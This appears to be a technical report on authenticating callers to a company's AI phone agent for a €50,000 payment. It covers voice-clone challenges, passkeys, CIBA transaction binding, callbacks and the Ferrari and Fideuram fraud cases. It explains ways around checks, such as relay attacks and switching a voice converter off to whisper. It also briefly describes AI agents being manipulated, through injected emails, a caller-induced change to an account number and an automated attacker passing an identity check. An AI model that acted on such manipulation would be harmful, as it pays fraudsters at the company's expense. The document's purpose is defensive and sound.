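When a caller correctly answers a secret question, the agent learns that the caller knows the answer. How strongly this supports the caller's claimed identity depends on how easily someone else could guess the answer, how it might leak, and whether a stolen answer would work again.

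| What the agent asks for | Guessing | Leakage | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, such as a date of birth | Often easy | Many organizations and relatives know it | The same answer works at many organizations, and the person can't change it |
| A passphrase agreed with this company | Very hard if the words are random | Only this company holds it, but the caller says it aloud | It works until somebody changes it |
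| An unrehearsed question about a shared experience | Depends on the question | Few people know, unless someone wrote it down | The questioner can ask something different next time |

A fraudster who finds the month and year of the director's birth in a company register has at most 31 days to choose from, so three guesses succeed about 10% of the time. If the secret is instead two words picked at random from a list of 2,000, there are four million combinations, and three guesses would succeed less than once in a million calls. This advantage disappears if the director chooses the words and uses the name of a dog that appears all over their social media.

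Personal data also leaks in more places. Suppose ten organizations hold the director's date of birth, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The chance that a passphrase held by only one company leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. These rates are invented, but whatever the true rates are, the director can replace a leaked passphrase.

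A passphrase can leak because the director has to say it. Someone in the same room can overhear it, and it may end up in a recording or transcript of the call. A fraudster can also ring the director, pretend to be the company's agent and ask for it.

Asking for only part of the secret phrase gives a little protection against eavesdroppers. If the phrase has six words and the authentication service asks for two at random, there are 15 possible pairs, so an eavesdropper who heard one call has a 1 in 15 chance of knowing both words requested on the next. The service has to keep asking for the same pair until the caller gets it right. Otherwise, the eavesdropper could hang up and call back until the familiar pair came up.

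These checks fail against a relay attack, in which the fraudster passes a genuine person's answers to the verifier in real time. For example, the fraudster might ring the director, claim to be from the company's security team, ask for the words the agent has just requested and repeat them to the agent. The same attack works on one-time codes. A passphrase is probably enough for the agent to tell a caller whether the company has approved an invoice, but it shouldn't be enough to release €50,000.

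### The Ferrari call

In one well-known case, an unrehearsed question foiled a deepfake scam. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes how a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages in July 2024 that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages mentioned a big acquisition and asked for discretion. The number and profile picture weren't the ones Vigna usually used.

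A live call followed, in which the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. He said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge. The executive grew suspicious and noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

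The question worked because an impostor could hardly have prepared for it. The book recommendation had never been a security answer, so it was unlikely to be in any stolen database, and the book's title (*Decalogue of Complexity*, followed by a long subtitle) was practically impossible to guess. The person asking also knew the answer first-hand and could judge a vague reply.

This is still only one case, which Bloomberg reported from unnamed people familiar with it, and Ferrari declined to comment. The executive was already suspicious, and the unfamiliar number gave him good reason to be. We would also be much less likely to hear about a fraudster who had read the victim's email and answered correctly.

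### Could an agent ask such a question?

Unlike a colleague, an AI agent hasn't spent time with the finance director. To ask about shared experiences, it would need records of them, such as the director's email, calendar or meeting notes. Relying on these records creates several problems.

The first problem is that attackers can target the records used to check a caller's identity. In the *Aegis* tests, the automated attacker got past the identity check only when the model could read customer records directly. A model with access to the director's mailbox could leak far more than a security answer.

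The questions also leak information. If the agent asks, "Which book did you recommend to Marco last week?", a fraudster learns that the director knows Marco and recommended a book to him. The fraudster can hang up, find out more and call again, or use the detail to sound convincing to Marco.

Written records also lack the main advantage of a shared experience, that few people know about it. A fraudster who sends a fake invoice may well have broken into somebody's email first, and could then look up the answer in the same messages the agent uses.

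The agent does share a history of calls and transactions with the director, so it could ask which supplier the director last asked about. An authentication service could choose the question and check the reply without showing the model the correct answer. But this works only if the earlier caller really was the director, and colleagues in the finance department would know many of the answers. An agent can use such questions as a small extra check, but a colleague who knows the director is better placed to ask an unrehearsed question.

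### Live challenges

In a live challenge, the agent asks the caller to speak in an unusual way, for example by whispering or raising their pitch. Voice conversion software is mostly trained on ordinary speech, so its output may have obvious flaws or stay in a normal voice.

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 20 tasks. The researchers recorded 100 people reading sentences normally and while performing the tasks, which gave 18,600 genuine recordings. They used FreeVC, a free voice converter, to convert each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, producing 1.6 million fakes.

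Their software scores each recording for signs of trouble:

score = ⅓ × [(1 − *C*) + *W* + (1 − *R*/5)]

*C* is 1 if the speaker performed the task and 0 if not. *W* is the share of the sentence's information that a speech recognizer failed to recover. *R* is an automatic rating of sound quality out of 5. Suppose the agent asks for a whisper. If a clone keeps speaking normally, the recognizer misses 40% of the information and the sound quality rates 3, the score is ⅓ × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. If a genuine caller whispers, the recognizer misses 10% and the quality rates 4, the score is ⅓ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.1. In their later experiments, the researchers treated speech scoring above 0.25 as fake.

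AUROC, the measure of success here, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 56.0% for ordinary speech and averaged 88.7% for the ten best tasks.

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Speaking over instrumental music | 98% |
| Cupping a hand over the mouth | 97% |
| Saying foreign words | 97% |
| Whispering | 92% |
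| Speaking in a high pitch | 86% |
| Speaking in a low pitch | 65% |
| Clapping while speaking | 51% |

The direction of a pitch change evidently matters. The researchers suggest that voice converters have been trained on too few high-pitched voices. They listed humming as a possible task but didn't test it.

A challenge takes about six seconds per sentence, and most participants said they were willing to do the tasks. But genuine callers can fail. Failing to perform the task adds 0.33 to the score, which alone exceeds the 0.25 limit. Listeners who checked a sample of the genuine recordings judged that about 5% of the whispers and 13% of the high-pitched recordings didn't follow the instructions. Someone with a speech impairment might find a task impossible, a problem Mittal and colleagues say still needs solving. The director who speaks through a synthetic voice would need a different check.

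On a harder set with equal numbers of real and fake recordings, the software was right 87.7% of the time. If it rejected real recordings as often as it accepted fake ones, it would reject about 123 of every 1,000 genuine callers. The recordings never went through a phone call, and noise suppression in calling software might remove the background music that the most successful task depends on.

### Ways around a challenge

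Improvements in cloning have already made some challenges useless. Mittal and colleagues found that six of the nine tasks in an earlier system, D-CAPTCHA, were ineffective against FreeVC, though all nine had worked against an older voice converter. They didn't test commercial cloning services, and they left out text-to-speech because the systems they looked at in 2024 were poor at emotion and rhythm. Their results may greatly overstate how well challenges work against a fraudster with this year's software. For example, asking a caller to say foreign words is probably a weaker test against a multilingual model like Qwen3-TTS.

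A model can learn to imitate a whisper from enough recordings of whispers, without simulating the physics of the human vocal tract. The researchers are therefore wrong to infer, from the lack of such a simulation, that some challenge will always defeat cloning software. Even if a suitable challenge always existed, the company would have to find it before the fraudsters' software caught up.

A fraudster may not need better software, either. In the tests, the converter processed recordings in which the impostor was already speaking over music or through a cupped hand. A real fraudster could convert clean speech first and add the music or a muffling filter afterwards, so the converter would never process the unusual sound. This should work for several of the best tasks, though not for whispering or high pitch, which change the voice itself.

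A fraudster could pass a whisper challenge by talking in the director's cloned voice, switching the voice converter off to whisper the test sentence, and then switching it back on. PITCH is designed to work without a sample of the claimed person's voice, so it checks whether the speech sounds real and follows the instructions, but not whose voice it is. Even a colleague might not notice the change, because whispering uses the vocal cords very little. An agent could compare the whisper with the director's enrolled voice, but whispers would probably be harder for a speaker verifier to match.

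A relay attack also passes the challenge. The fraudster rings the real director, pretends to be the bank and says, "For security, please whisper this sentence." The fraudster relays the whisper live to the company's agent, which hears the director's real voice completing the task correctly. Choosing a random sentence for each call stops the fraudster from using an old recording, but not from passing the request on. If the sentence named the amount and the new payee, the director would at least have a chance to notice the fraud.

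A passed challenge is therefore some evidence that the caller isn't using a particular kind of cloning software at that moment. An agent could reasonably add a challenge after a bad detector score, since it takes only a few seconds. The agent shouldn't treat a pass as grounds for identifying the caller as the director in the session record.

### Whether a human listener can help

A company might want its agent to pass doubtful calls to an employee. This makes sense only if the employee can do something the software can't, and recognizing a synthetic voice doesn't seem to be one of those things.

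In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short clips from imitation scam calls to 22 people in the United States. Two men recorded half the clips, and commercial speech software produced the other half from the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most said they were "somewhat" or "very" confident about many of the clips they got wrong.

The listeners couldn't tell the two groups of voices apart, but there is little sign that they systematically mistook each for the other. Their sensitivity, which measures how well people separate the groups regardless of which answer they favour, was close to zero. This is a better measure than their score of 37.5%. The paper overstates the result when it describes that score as worse than guessing. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so people who said "unsure"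 a quarter of the time and tossed a coin otherwise would get the same score.

In their explanations, many listeners cited "um", pauses and audible breathing as signs of a human, but the researchers had written hesitations into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. Listeners also labelled some of the real men as AI because they sounded flat or too smooth. Training didn't seem to help much. Listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got 6.4 of the 16 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

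The study was small, with only four voices and clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The synthetic voices were stock voices, not copies of anyone the listeners knew. An employee who has worked with the finance director for ten years might do better. The Ferrari executive perhaps did when he noticed the mechanical intonation, but his case is weak evidence for relying on colleagues to detect a synthetic voice.

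Mittal and colleagues got a similar result with ordinary speech. On their hard set of recordings, people were right 52.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Challenges raised accuracy to 84.9% for a cupped hand and 84.5% for high pitch, but only to 69.6% for whispering.

They also tested whether people and software do better together, on the ten best tasks and ordinary speech:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
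|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who see the software's verdict and can change their minds | 79.4% |
| People, unless the software is more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

Decisions were less accurate the more say people had, though the paper presents the third arrangement as a success because it improves on people alone. Listeners who were wrong switched to the software's correct answer only 45.4% of the time, and listeners who were right switched to its wrong answer 29.8% of the time.

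When the software could overrule people, accuracy on ordinary speech was 88.4%, higher than on six of the ten challenges. This also casts doubt on how much the challenges themselves contributed. The 88.4% is hard to reconcile with the software's near-chance AUROC on ordinary speech, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

An agent shouldn't transfer the call about the €50,000 payment just to have an employee listen for a fake voice. The employee can help by calling the director on a stored number, or by asking the caller about something the employee and the director did together. If the caller can't answer, the employee has good reason to stop the payment. A correct answer is encouraging, but the payment tool should still require the director's approval through a second channel, because the caller may have read the director's email or have the director on another line.

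## Proof from a device key tied to the exact transaction

A fraudster can relay a passphrase or a whispered sentence because it works for anyone who can repeat it. A passkey is a private key, in effect a very large secret number, that the director's phone holds or a cloud service syncs among the director's devices. The phone signs messages with the key but never sends the key to the company. The director doesn't know the number, so a fraudster can't talk the director into reading it out.

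### How a passkey login works

When the director enrolls, the phone creates a pair of matching keys for one particular service. It keeps the private key and gives the company the public key, which the company stores with the director's account. As with a voiceprint, the company has to be sure at this point that it is dealing with the director. Later logins work as follows:

1. The company's server sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once. Temoshok and colleagues require at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 quintillion values.
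2. The director's phone checks which service is asking. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys, the software chooses the key by the site's domain name, so a passkey for company.example does nothing on company-security.example.
3. The director unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone checks this itself and doesn't send it to the company.
4. The phone signs the challenge and the service's name with the private key.
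5. The server uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent.

None of these steps uses sound, so a cloned voice does not help an attacker forge the signature. The NIST guidelines require keys that would take an attacker about 2¹¹² operations to break, or roughly 160 trillion years at a trillion operations a second. The voice could still help a fraudster persuade somebody, such as the director or an employee who can enroll a new phone.

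Step 2 makes the login phishing-resistant. Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance as the protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. If a fraudster lures the director to a fake login page, the phone won't sign, even if the director is fooled, because it has no key for that page's name.

The guidelines also describe authentication intent, which requires the user to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button. This makes it harder for malicious software to use the key unnoticed. A face scan alone may not show intent, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else.

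The current revision of NIST's guidelines (Temoshok et al.) added synced passkeys. Syncing helps people who lose a phone, but it also lets the key leave the device, so someone who took over the director's cloud account might obtain it. At the highest of their three assurance levels, the guidelines allow only keys that can't leave their hardware. A company could reasonably require such a key from anyone who can release €50,000.

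### Getting a signature during a phone call

A telephone call has no domain name for the phone to check, and the agent can't send a challenge to a passkey by speaking. The company therefore needs a second channel, such as an internet connection to an app on the director's phone.

Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out a standard for this, usually called CIBA. The first use they list is a call centre agent who wants to authenticate a caller. Companies already offer services of this kind: the identity app itsme, for example, has one based on CIBA. The process has four steps:

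1. The agent's software sends the authentication service a request that identifies one user.
2. The service replies immediately with a random request ID and a time limit, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example.
3. The service contacts that user's device. The user proves who they are and approves or declines.
4. The agent's software collects the result, either by asking every few seconds or by waiting for a notification. An approval comes with a signed statement of who gave it, called an ID token. A refusal or a timeout produces an error.

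The caller can't choose where the request goes if the service sends it to the device already on record and not to a number the caller supplies. A fraudster who gives the finance director's name then triggers a prompt on the real director's phone.

CIBA doesn't specify how the user proves their identity, so the app can use a passkey. The passkey resists phishing because the director's phone responds only to the genuine authentication service, but it can't show whether the director is on the call that caused the prompt.

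CIBA uses a binding message, a short text such as "W4SCT" that appears on both devices so that the user can check that the two match. On a phone call, the agent would read it aloud. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept this method, because people may approve without comparing. They require a secret to be transferred from one channel to the other. For example, the agent could read out six random digits for the director to type into the app. The digits must expire within ten minutes and work only once. Letting the user pick from a short list isn't accepted, because people could guess.

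A product can therefore follow CIBA and still use a method that NIST rejects. A more recent profile of the standard, from the Australian identity service ConnectID (2026), makes the binding message mandatory but describes it as a statement of purpose. From such a message, the director would learn what the request is for, but not necessarily which call it came from. A company buying such a service should ask whether the user has to type something from the call.

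### The €50,000 call, field by field

Transaction binding ties the director's approval to one stated payment. Asking the director only to "confirm it's you" isn't enough for the €50,000 payment, because the agent could then use the approval for a different one.

European payment law calls this dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The provider may accept the code only once. The code can be a digital signature instead of a number that people can read, according to an introductory paragraph reproduced by EU Monitor.

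These rules apply to banks and other payment providers, not to a company's phone agent. They let regulators exempt dedicated business payment systems that are at least as secure. The company's bank therefore may not show the director the payment details, so the company needs its own check.

*Financial-grade API* (Tonge, Heenan and colleagues, 2019), a draft version of CIBA for financial services, requires the requesting software to sign each request. Its example is a payment of £165.88 to ACME Inc. The table adapts this example to the €50,000 call, with invented values.

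| Field in the signed request | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Accounts-payable agent | Identifies the software that asked |
| `aud` | The company's authentication service | Stops another service from accepting the request |
| `iat`, `nbf`, `exp` | 14:02, 14:02, 14:07 | Give the time of the request and the period in which it is valid |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Distinguishes this request from every other |
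| `login_hint` | The director's staff number | Selects whose app gets the prompt |
| `binding_message` | 482913 | Ties the prompt to this call |
| `amount`, `currency` | 50000.00, EUR | State the sum |
| `creditor_account` | Hartwell Supplies and its full new account number | States who gets the money |

The last two rows are part of an example, not a required format. The company would also have to change the ordinary CIBA process so that the app asks for the six digits instead of displaying them.

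The agent has saved the supplier's new account number as a draft. Its software builds the request from that draft rather than from the language model's summary of the call, so the director sees the account that would receive the money. The app displays "Pay €50,000.00 to Hartwell Supplies" with the full account number, and asks for the six-digit code from the call. The director types the code, reads the details, unlocks the passkey and approves.

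The agent's signature on the request proves what the company asked for, but not what the director approved. For that, the director's phone has to sign something that depends on the payment. One way is to calculate the passkey's challenge with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint:

challenge = hash(random number, request ID, amount, currency, payee's name, payee's account)

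The authentication service has all the inputs, so it can recalculate the challenge. If anyone changes a digit of the account number, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. Some devices can't cover all the details. A question sent to the European Banking Authority (EBA) concerned hardware tokens that accept only digits, and so can't calculate a code from a full international account number, which includes letters.

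The service should also add the request ID and the payment details to the result it returns before signing it. In the example that Fernandez and colleagues give, the core of an ID token contains who issued it, whom it concerns, which software it is for, and when it was issued and expires, but no amount or payee. The token is required to include the request ID only when the service sends the result straight to the agent's software, a method that Tonge and colleagues prohibit. A payment tool that checked only for a valid token about the finance director could therefore release the wrong payment.

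The payment tool then compares the signed result with the payment it is about to send:

| Payment that the tool receives | Decision |
|---|---|
| €50,000 to the approved account | Pass to the second approver |
| €50,000 to an account that differs by one digit | Refuse |
| €50,500 to the approved account | Refuse |
| €50,000 to the approved account, for the second time | Refuse, because the approval has been used |

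This also protects the company from its own agent's mistakes. If the language model misheard the account number, the director can spot the error on the screen. If the caller persuades the model to "correct" the number after the approval, the tool rejects the payment.

The approval shows that the director agreed to this payment, but not that the director is the caller. The caller might be an assistant in the same office or a fraudster who has the director on another line. The session record should therefore list an approval of one payment, and not mark the caller as authenticated for the rest of the call.

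### One-time codes read aloud

A relay attack works as well on a texted code as on a passphrase. Many companies would text the director a code and have the agent ask the caller for it. The fraudster's request makes the company send the code, and the fraudster then only has to persuade the director to read it out.

For this reason, Temoshok and colleagues don't count any code that people enter by hand as phishing-resistant. Nothing ties the code to the session in which the verifier receives it. The six digits in the €50,000 example have the same weakness. They travel in the opposite direction, from the agent to the app, but a fraudster can relay them to the director just as easily. They are meant to stop accidental approvals.

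The guidelines also classify codes sent over the phone network, by text or voice call, as restricted. No other method had that status when NIST published the guidelines. An organization that uses these codes has to accept the risk, warn users about it, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for when NIST no longer allows them. Before sending a code, it should consider signs that a fraudster has taken over the number, such as a recent change of SIM card. The guidelines don't allow email for this kind of check.

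An app that generates one-time codes avoids the phone network, but the company has to store a copy of the secret that produces them, and a thief who steals that copy can generate valid codes. With a device key, the company stores only the customer's public key, which a thief can't use to sign anything.

One-time codes can still be tied to a transaction. The director could get a text showing the code 481920, the amount of €50,000 and the payee, Hartwell Supplies, and the company's software could reject that code for any other payment. The fraudster can still relay the code but can't use it to pay someone else, and the director has a chance to notice the payee.

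| Proof | Can a fraudster relay it? | Does it work for a different payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-time code | Yes | Yes |
| One-time code for one payment | Yes | No |
| Passkey login to a website | No | Yes, if the login is all that the site requires |
| Passkey approval of one payment during a call | There is no code to steal, but the director can be talked into approving | No |

Guessing a code is a much smaller problem. The European rules require a block after at most five failures in a row, and five guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 200,000 chance of succeeding. The rules also forbid revealing which part of a failed authentication was wrong, which many voice agents did in the simulated bank calls.

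### What can still go wrong

Transaction binding stops anyone from changing a payment after the director has approved it, or from reusing the approval. It gives much less protection against four other problems.

A fraudster might persuade the director to approve the payment by ringing and saying, "Someone is trying to take €50,000 from your company. Enter this code and press Approve to block it." The code will be correct, because the agent has just read it to the fraudster, and the signature will be genuine. Binding helps only if the director notices that the screen shows "Pay" and not "Block". Neither NIST nor the CIBA standards give figures for how often people notice, so a company should test its own wording on employees.

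If a forged letter from the supplier has fooled the director, reading the screen carefully won't help, because it shows the same details as the letter. Under a planned EU law described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, payment providers would have to check that the payee's name matches the account and refuse the payment if it doesn't. That should catch a fraudster who uses the supplier's name with an account held in another name. Providers would also be liable for the full amount if a fraudster initiated or changed a payment, but this may not cover a payment that the director chose to make because of a forged letter.

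The law isn't in force yet. EU governments adopted their position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but the Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

**Repeated prompts.** A fraudster can keep triggering requests until the director approves one to make them stop. Suppose the director has a 1% chance of wrongly approving any given prompt. Over 50 prompts, the chance of at least one approval is

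1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With a limit of three prompts, the chance that the director approves a fraudulent one is about 3%. Binding the approval to the transaction doesn't help, since the director would be approving exactly the payment the fraudster wants. Temoshok and colleagues recommend limiting the number of prompts. Requiring the director to type in a code also helps, because a director who isn't on the call doesn't have the code unless the fraudster supplies it.

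CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the user must give before the service sends a prompt. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that call centres using caller ID to identify callers should usually be able to skip it, but this seems unwise because fraudsters can easily spoof a number. Tonge and colleagues prefer a temporary identifier generated by the user's device. The director would get the identifier from the app and give it to the agent, so a fraudster who knew only the director's name or number couldn't trigger a prompt.

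Malware that controls the app on the director's phone could display a €50 payment to a familiar supplier while the phone signs a €50,000 payment to someone else. The signature would be valid because it is tied to the transaction data, not to what the director saw. Keeping the key in secure hardware prevents the malware from copying it, but not necessarily from using it. The European rules require payment providers to reduce this risk by running sensitive software in a separate secure environment and checking whether anyone has altered the software or device. A second approver with another phone would also help.

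A stolen phone is less of a threat. Temoshok and colleagues normally require the key to be unlocked separately from the phone, so a thief who takes an unlocked phone still needs the director's PIN, face or fingerprint to approve anything.

**An approval meant for another call.** Tonge and colleagues warn that a fraudster could start a request at the same time as a genuine one. Suppose the director calls to ask about an invoice while a fraudster, on another line, asks for the €50,000 payment. If the two resulting prompts both say "Confirm it's you", the director can't tell them apart and may approve the fraudster's. With binding, the director can see that one prompt is for a payment they didn't request. The typed code protects even a director who doesn't read the screen, because the code from the director's own call won't work for the fraudster's request.

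### When the caller is the customer's AI assistant

A customer's AI assistant needs its own credential, separate from the customer's passkey or PIN. The finance director might approve one with these terms:

| Term | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Who gave the authority | The finance director |
| Who holds it | The assistant, identified by its own public key |
| Permitted actions | Ask about invoices, and pay approved invoices to existing payees |
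| Limits | €1,000 per payment and €3,000 in total |
| Expiry | 24 hours |

The director approves the terms in the app with a passkey, and the authentication service signs them. When the assistant contacts the company, the company sends it a fresh challenge, which the assistant signs with its own private key to prove that it is the holder named in the credential. The company's tools then enforce the limits as they would for a human caller, regardless of how the assistant sounds.

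The assistant can't usefully read a signature out over the phone. Its software could send the proof over the internet during the call, with a code linking the proof to the call. But if both sides are software and have an internet connection, they may have little reason to use the phone.

The director must also be able to withdraw the authority. If the company checks only the expiry time, a thief who steals the credential and the assistant's private key could use them for up to 24 hours after the director cancels the credential. The company can prevent this by checking with the authentication service before each payment that the credential is still valid. In either case, the total limit caps the loss at €3,000.

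A valid credential doesn't show that the assistant is doing what the director wants. If a malicious email tricks the assistant into paying a fake invoice, its signature will still be genuine. The company can reduce this risk by allowing payments only for invoices it has approved separately.

### Standards for AI agents in 2026

Several industry groups are trying to standardize this kind of delegation, mostly for online shopping. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind the passkey standards, set up a working group on how AI agents authenticate and act for users. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair it (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Another FIDO group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is working on payments that agents initiate.

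The payments group is starting from two existing designs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers delegation and authorization. A recent version lets agents pay when the user isn't present, for example to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, according to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which works with AP2, keeps a tamper-proof record of what the user approved. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as contributions that the group will evaluate and develop further, so neither is yet a FIDO standard.

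When an agent pays without the user present, the user's approval is also tied less closely to the transaction. Someone who tells an agent to buy two tickets for up to €200 has approved a limit, but not an exact price or perhaps a particular seller. The European rules on dynamic linking require a specific amount and payee, so such a payment seems to need an exemption or a further approval once the agent has found the tickets.

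Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for feedback. It would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorized the agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their separate protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that a single standard probably won't prevail.

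Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents need a verifiable identity, defined limits, and authority that traces back to a person who can revoke it. In September he said merchants and banks still needed a way to verify this. He also pointed out that OAuth, the widely used system that CIBA builds on, already supports limited, revocable permissions.

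A company can therefore issue such credentials to its own customers' assistants without waiting for a common standard. It probably can't yet verify a credential from every assistant that might call. Until it can, the agent should treat an assistant without a recognized credential like any other unauthenticated caller, giving it only public information and asking the customer to approve anything more in the app.

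## Calling back, second approvers and account recovery

The finance director can't approve a payment in an app after losing the phone it runs on, and an approval gives little protection if a forged letter has already fooled the director. So the company also needs a way to check requests by telephone, controls that limit the loss when a check fails, and a safe way to replace a lost key.

### Calling a number stored earlier

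Caller ID, even when signed, shows at most which line an incoming call came from. When the company dials a number itself, the phone network routes the call to that number's line. If a fraudster calls with the director's cloned voice and a spoofed number, the agent can hang up and call the director's number on file. The director's phone then rings, and neither the cloned voice nor the spoofed number helps the fraudster answer it.

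On the €50,000 call, a callback could work like this:

1. The agent saves the request as a draft, tells the caller that the company will ring the director, and ends the call.
2. The authentication service looks up the director's number in the company's records. It ignores any number the caller gave, including "my new mobile".
3. It checks whether anyone has changed the stored number in the past 30 days. If so, it uses the previous number or a different kind of check.
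4. Where the phone company offers the information, it checks whether the number has recently moved to a new SIM card or forwards its calls.
5. It places a new call and states the amount and the payee. The director enters a PIN on the keypad to approve, or presses a single key to reject.
6. It records an approval of this payment only.

Thirty days is only an example, but the company needs a limit of this kind. Otherwise a fraudster can call once to "update" the director's number and again a week later to ask for the payment.

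Step 4 is there because of SIM swaps, in which a fraudster persuades or bribes a phone company employee to move the director's number to a SIM card they hold. The director's own phone loses service, and the callback reaches the fraudster. A fraudster can also redirect the callback without a new SIM by turning on call forwarding, either by getting into the director's phone account or by talking the director into dialing a forwarding code. People also change SIM cards when they buy a new phone, so a recent change is a reason to use another check, not proof of fraud.

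The PIN protects against an assistant or a relative who picks up the phone. It doesn't help if the fraudster has already tricked the director into approving. Regular callbacks also give fraudsters another kind of call to imitate, so the director should always be free to hang up and ring the company's published number.

### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters got Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, to send about €95 million abroad. The story came out in September. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, it happened as follows:

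1. Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message in the name of Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The sender wanted urgent help with an overseas transaction.
2. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm confirmed the instruction.
3. Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts.
4. Fideuram noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries.

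Molesini knew the lawyer, Paolo Nastasi, personally and thought he recognized his voice, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The sum was also normal for such a deal. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) adds details from a Milan court's seizure decree. The first message did not come from the number Molesini had for Messina. Dario Tramarin, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, also got a WhatsApp message. The sender posed as the company's chief executive and told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini's request came, it seemed to confirm the message.

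The cloned voice was almost certainly Nastasi's alone. The Reuters story and the Italian reports attribute only the lawyer's voice to AI, and Messina's supposed contact was in writing. A subheading on one site that carried the Reuters story can give a different impression because it mentions both the chief executive and a lawyer. Reuters doesn't explain how anyone established that the caller used software and wasn't just a good mimic.

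The reports also disagree about the money. Reuters' figures of €53 million recovered and €36 million missing leave about €6 million unexplained. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) says that at least €36 million is missing. The decree's figures, as Williams gives them, add up to the full €95.18 million:

| Date | Transfers | Amount | Destination | What happened to it |
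|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 1 | €4.98 million | A Portuguese company | See next row |
| 24 February | 6 | About €47.6 million | Other Portuguese companies | €13.1 million frozen and €39.5 million missing, from both days |
| 25 February | 4 | €42.6 million | An account in Hong Kong | All returned |

La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also puts the missing sum at €39.5 million, so that is probably the best figure. The decree's figures imply that more than half of the money went to Portugal first, although several reports say most of it went to China and Hong Kong.

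### Which control would have stopped it

Molesini could very probably have stopped the fraud by calling Messina on the number he already had. Tramarin could have done the same with Fideuram's chief executive. If neither executive had answered, the right response would have been to wait.

Stronger authentication of the two men, such as a passkey, would not have helped, because they were who they said they were. A detector might have flagged the lawyer's call, but it would have had nothing to examine in the messages and documents.

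The lawyer's call seemed to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the same people had arranged both. Suppose that after the first message Molesini had put the chance of fraud at 20%, so the odds were 4 to 1 that the request was genuine. Suppose also that a lawyer rings to confirm 80% of genuine deals, and that fraudsters stage such a call 60% of the time. The odds after the call are then

4 × (0.80 / 0.60) ≈ 5.3 to 1

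and the chance of fraud has fallen only to about 16%. Someone who mistook the lawyer for an independent witness might assume that only 1% of frauds would come with such a call. That would make the odds 320 to 1 and the chance of fraud about 0.3%. A callback to Messina's usual number could justify that much confidence, because the fraudsters would have needed control of his phone line to answer it.

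An agent can make the same mistake as Molesini. If a caller asks for €50,000 and an email that appears to come from the supplier gives the same account number, the same person may be behind both. The agent should treat a confirmation as independent only if the company chose whom to contact and how.

### When two approvers fail together

A second approver is valuable if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly approve 10% of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve 1% of the fraudulent payments. If the second person approves 60% of the frauds that the first let through, 6% will get past both. If the second approves everything the first approves, 10% will, which is no better than with one approver.

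At Fideuram, a second person handled the payments, but the fraudsters had prepared him in advance, and he was acting on his chairman's word. Companies can prevent some of these joint failures:

| What the approvers have in common | Why both approve | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| They rely on the same forged letter | The payment matches the letter | One of them calls the supplier on a number from an older contract |
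| One is the other's boss | The junior person doesn't want to object | The second approver works outside the first one's department and can refuse without giving reasons |
| The fraudster has contacted both | Each seems to confirm the other's story | Each calls the supposed source on a stored number |
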